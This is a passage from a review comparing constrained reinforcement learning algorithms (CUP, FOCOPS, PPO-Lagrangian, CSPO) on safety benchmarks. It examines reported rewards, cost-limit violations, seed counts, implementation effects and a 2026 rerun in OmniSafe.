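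CUP earned the most reward on three of the four navigation tasks. It had stayed within the limit on MuJoCo, but here it exceeded the limit on three tasks, by 7% on PointButton, 23% on CarGoal and 18% on CarButton. Among the algorithms that stayed within the limit, CUP earned the most reward on PointGoal, TRPO-Lagrangian on CarGoal, and FOCOPS on both Button tasks.

The paper's discussion is more favourable to CUP than its table is. The discussion lists CUP's reward on PointButton as 21.27 "within the safety region", but the table lists 19.52, at a cost above the limit. The discussion also describes CPO's cost on CarGoal as higher than CUP's, but it was slightly lower (30.50 against 30.81).

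The number of seeds is uncertain too. The table's caption gives ten, but the caption of the Safety Gym learning curves gives three. With three seeds, a single unusual run could change the ranking of the algorithms.

### How much the code matters

In reinforcement learning, implementations of the same algorithm often perform very differently. *On-Policy Algorithms*, a benchmark page from the OmniSafe library, compares the library's versions of standard unconstrained algorithms with those in other libraries. On a task with the Ant robot, OmniSafe's PPO scored 4,296 and the Tianshou library's scored 2,607. For a basic policy gradient method, the scores were 2,769 and 145.

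The second gap is a factor of 19, larger than the gap between the two FOCOPS scores on Humanoid. A score copied from one paper into another's table is therefore almost meaningless. Comparisons are more informative when one group runs every algorithm in one library, so that details such as observation handling are the same.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* compares CUP with PPO-Lagrangian and CPPOPID on four tasks, with 10 million time steps and five seeds. It examines the costs of individual episodes as well as the average. PPO-Lagrangian sought higher rewards but had more extreme costs. CPPOPID reduced these extremes with a PID controller, which adjusts the multiplier according to the size, history and trend of the violation. According to OmniSafe, CUP's projection kept its distribution of violations below the limit.

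That result is encouraging for CUP, but the plots leave out all points more than three standard deviations from the mean. A safety comparison should include those points because they are the most dangerous episodes.

### A rerun of both methods in 2026

Belouadah and colleagues ran FOCOPS, CUP and nine other existing algorithms in OmniSafe to evaluate their own method, CSPO. They chose nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a newer collection, and used five seeds, 10 million time steps and a cost limit of 25. The speed tasks penalise excessive speed instead of all movement, so their scores aren't comparable with those above.

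The table gives interquartile means (the average of the middle half of the results) over the last 100 of 500 epochs.

| Task | Two-stage method | PPO-Lagrangian | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | FOCOPS: 5,296 (26.7) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| HalfCheetah | FOCOPS: 2,871 (20.3) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,008 (15.5) |
| Swimmer | FOCOPS: 49.5 (30.2) | 64.3 (30.5) | 91.4 (4.8) |
| CarGoal | FOCOPS: 20.8 (31.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 27.1 (24.0) |
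| PointGoal | FOCOPS: 15.6 (30.8) | 21.8 (22.0) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| Ant | CUP: 2,840 (26.6) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| PointButton | CUP: 3.6 (30.1) | 9.1 (24.1) | 10.2 (24.4) |

Of these tasks, HalfCheetah is the only one where the two-stage method stayed within the cost limit of 25, and the only one where it earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. On Humanoid, CarGoal, PointGoal, Ant and PointButton, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward at a lower cost. FOCOPS's violations on Swimmer, CarGoal and PointGoal are too large to be chance, since their confidence intervals lie entirely above the limit. CUP's intervals on Ant and PointButton include the limit. PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on Humanoid, Swimmer and CarGoal.

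FOCOPS and CUP rank in the lower half of all the algorithms tested on most of these tasks. At least five other algorithms got more reward than FOCOPS on Swimmer, and at least seven got more than the two-stage method on Humanoid, CarGoal, PointGoal, Ant and PointButton. Several of these algorithms are no newer than CUP, including CPO, which got a reward of 6,213 on Humanoid with a cost of 18.3.

This is the strongest evidence available on how the two methods compare with others, because Belouadah and colleagues had no stake in either. However, they had a stake in CSPO and chose its main setting separately for walking and navigation tasks, so CSPO's lead deserves more caution than the ranking of the older algorithms.

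The settings may also have put FOCOPS and CUP at a disadvantage to PPO-Lagrangian. Their learning rate for $\nu$ was 0.01, compared with 0.035 for PPO-Lagrangian, so they responded more slowly to violations. FOCOPS took about an eighth as many gradient steps on the same amount of data, because its minibatches had 512 steps instead of the 64 used in the original papers. OmniSafe's version of FOCOPS also differs somewhat from the published one. Rerunning the experiments with equal learning rates for $\nu$ would show how much of PPO-Lagrangian's lead comes from the difference in rates.

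Another explanation, from Belouadah and colleagues, is that the projections in FOCOPS and CUP mainly enforce the cost limit and may not produce the best policy within it. If that were the main problem, we would expect these methods to stay within the limit but get low reward. On most of the tasks in the table, they got less reward and also exceeded the limit. A Lagrange multiplier that rises too slowly explains the violations better, though it doesn't explain the low reward.

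### Results that hold across studies

Some findings recur across comparisons, which makes them more credible than any single score. On HalfCheetah, a running task, FOCOPS beat PPO-Lagrangian by 41% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and by 56% in Belouadah and colleagues' tests. On PointGoal, a navigation task, both Yang and colleagues and Belouadah and colleagues found that FOCOPS earned less reward than PPO-Lagrangian and exceeded the limit by more than 20%.

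Other results reversed. FOCOPS earned nearly ten times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian on Humanoid in its own paper but 17% less in the 2026 rerun. CUP earned about four times as much as PPO-Lagrangian on PointButton in its own paper but less than half as much in the rerun. The reruns use newer versions of the tasks with different costs, but in both cases the large advantage appeared only when the method's own developers ran the baseline.
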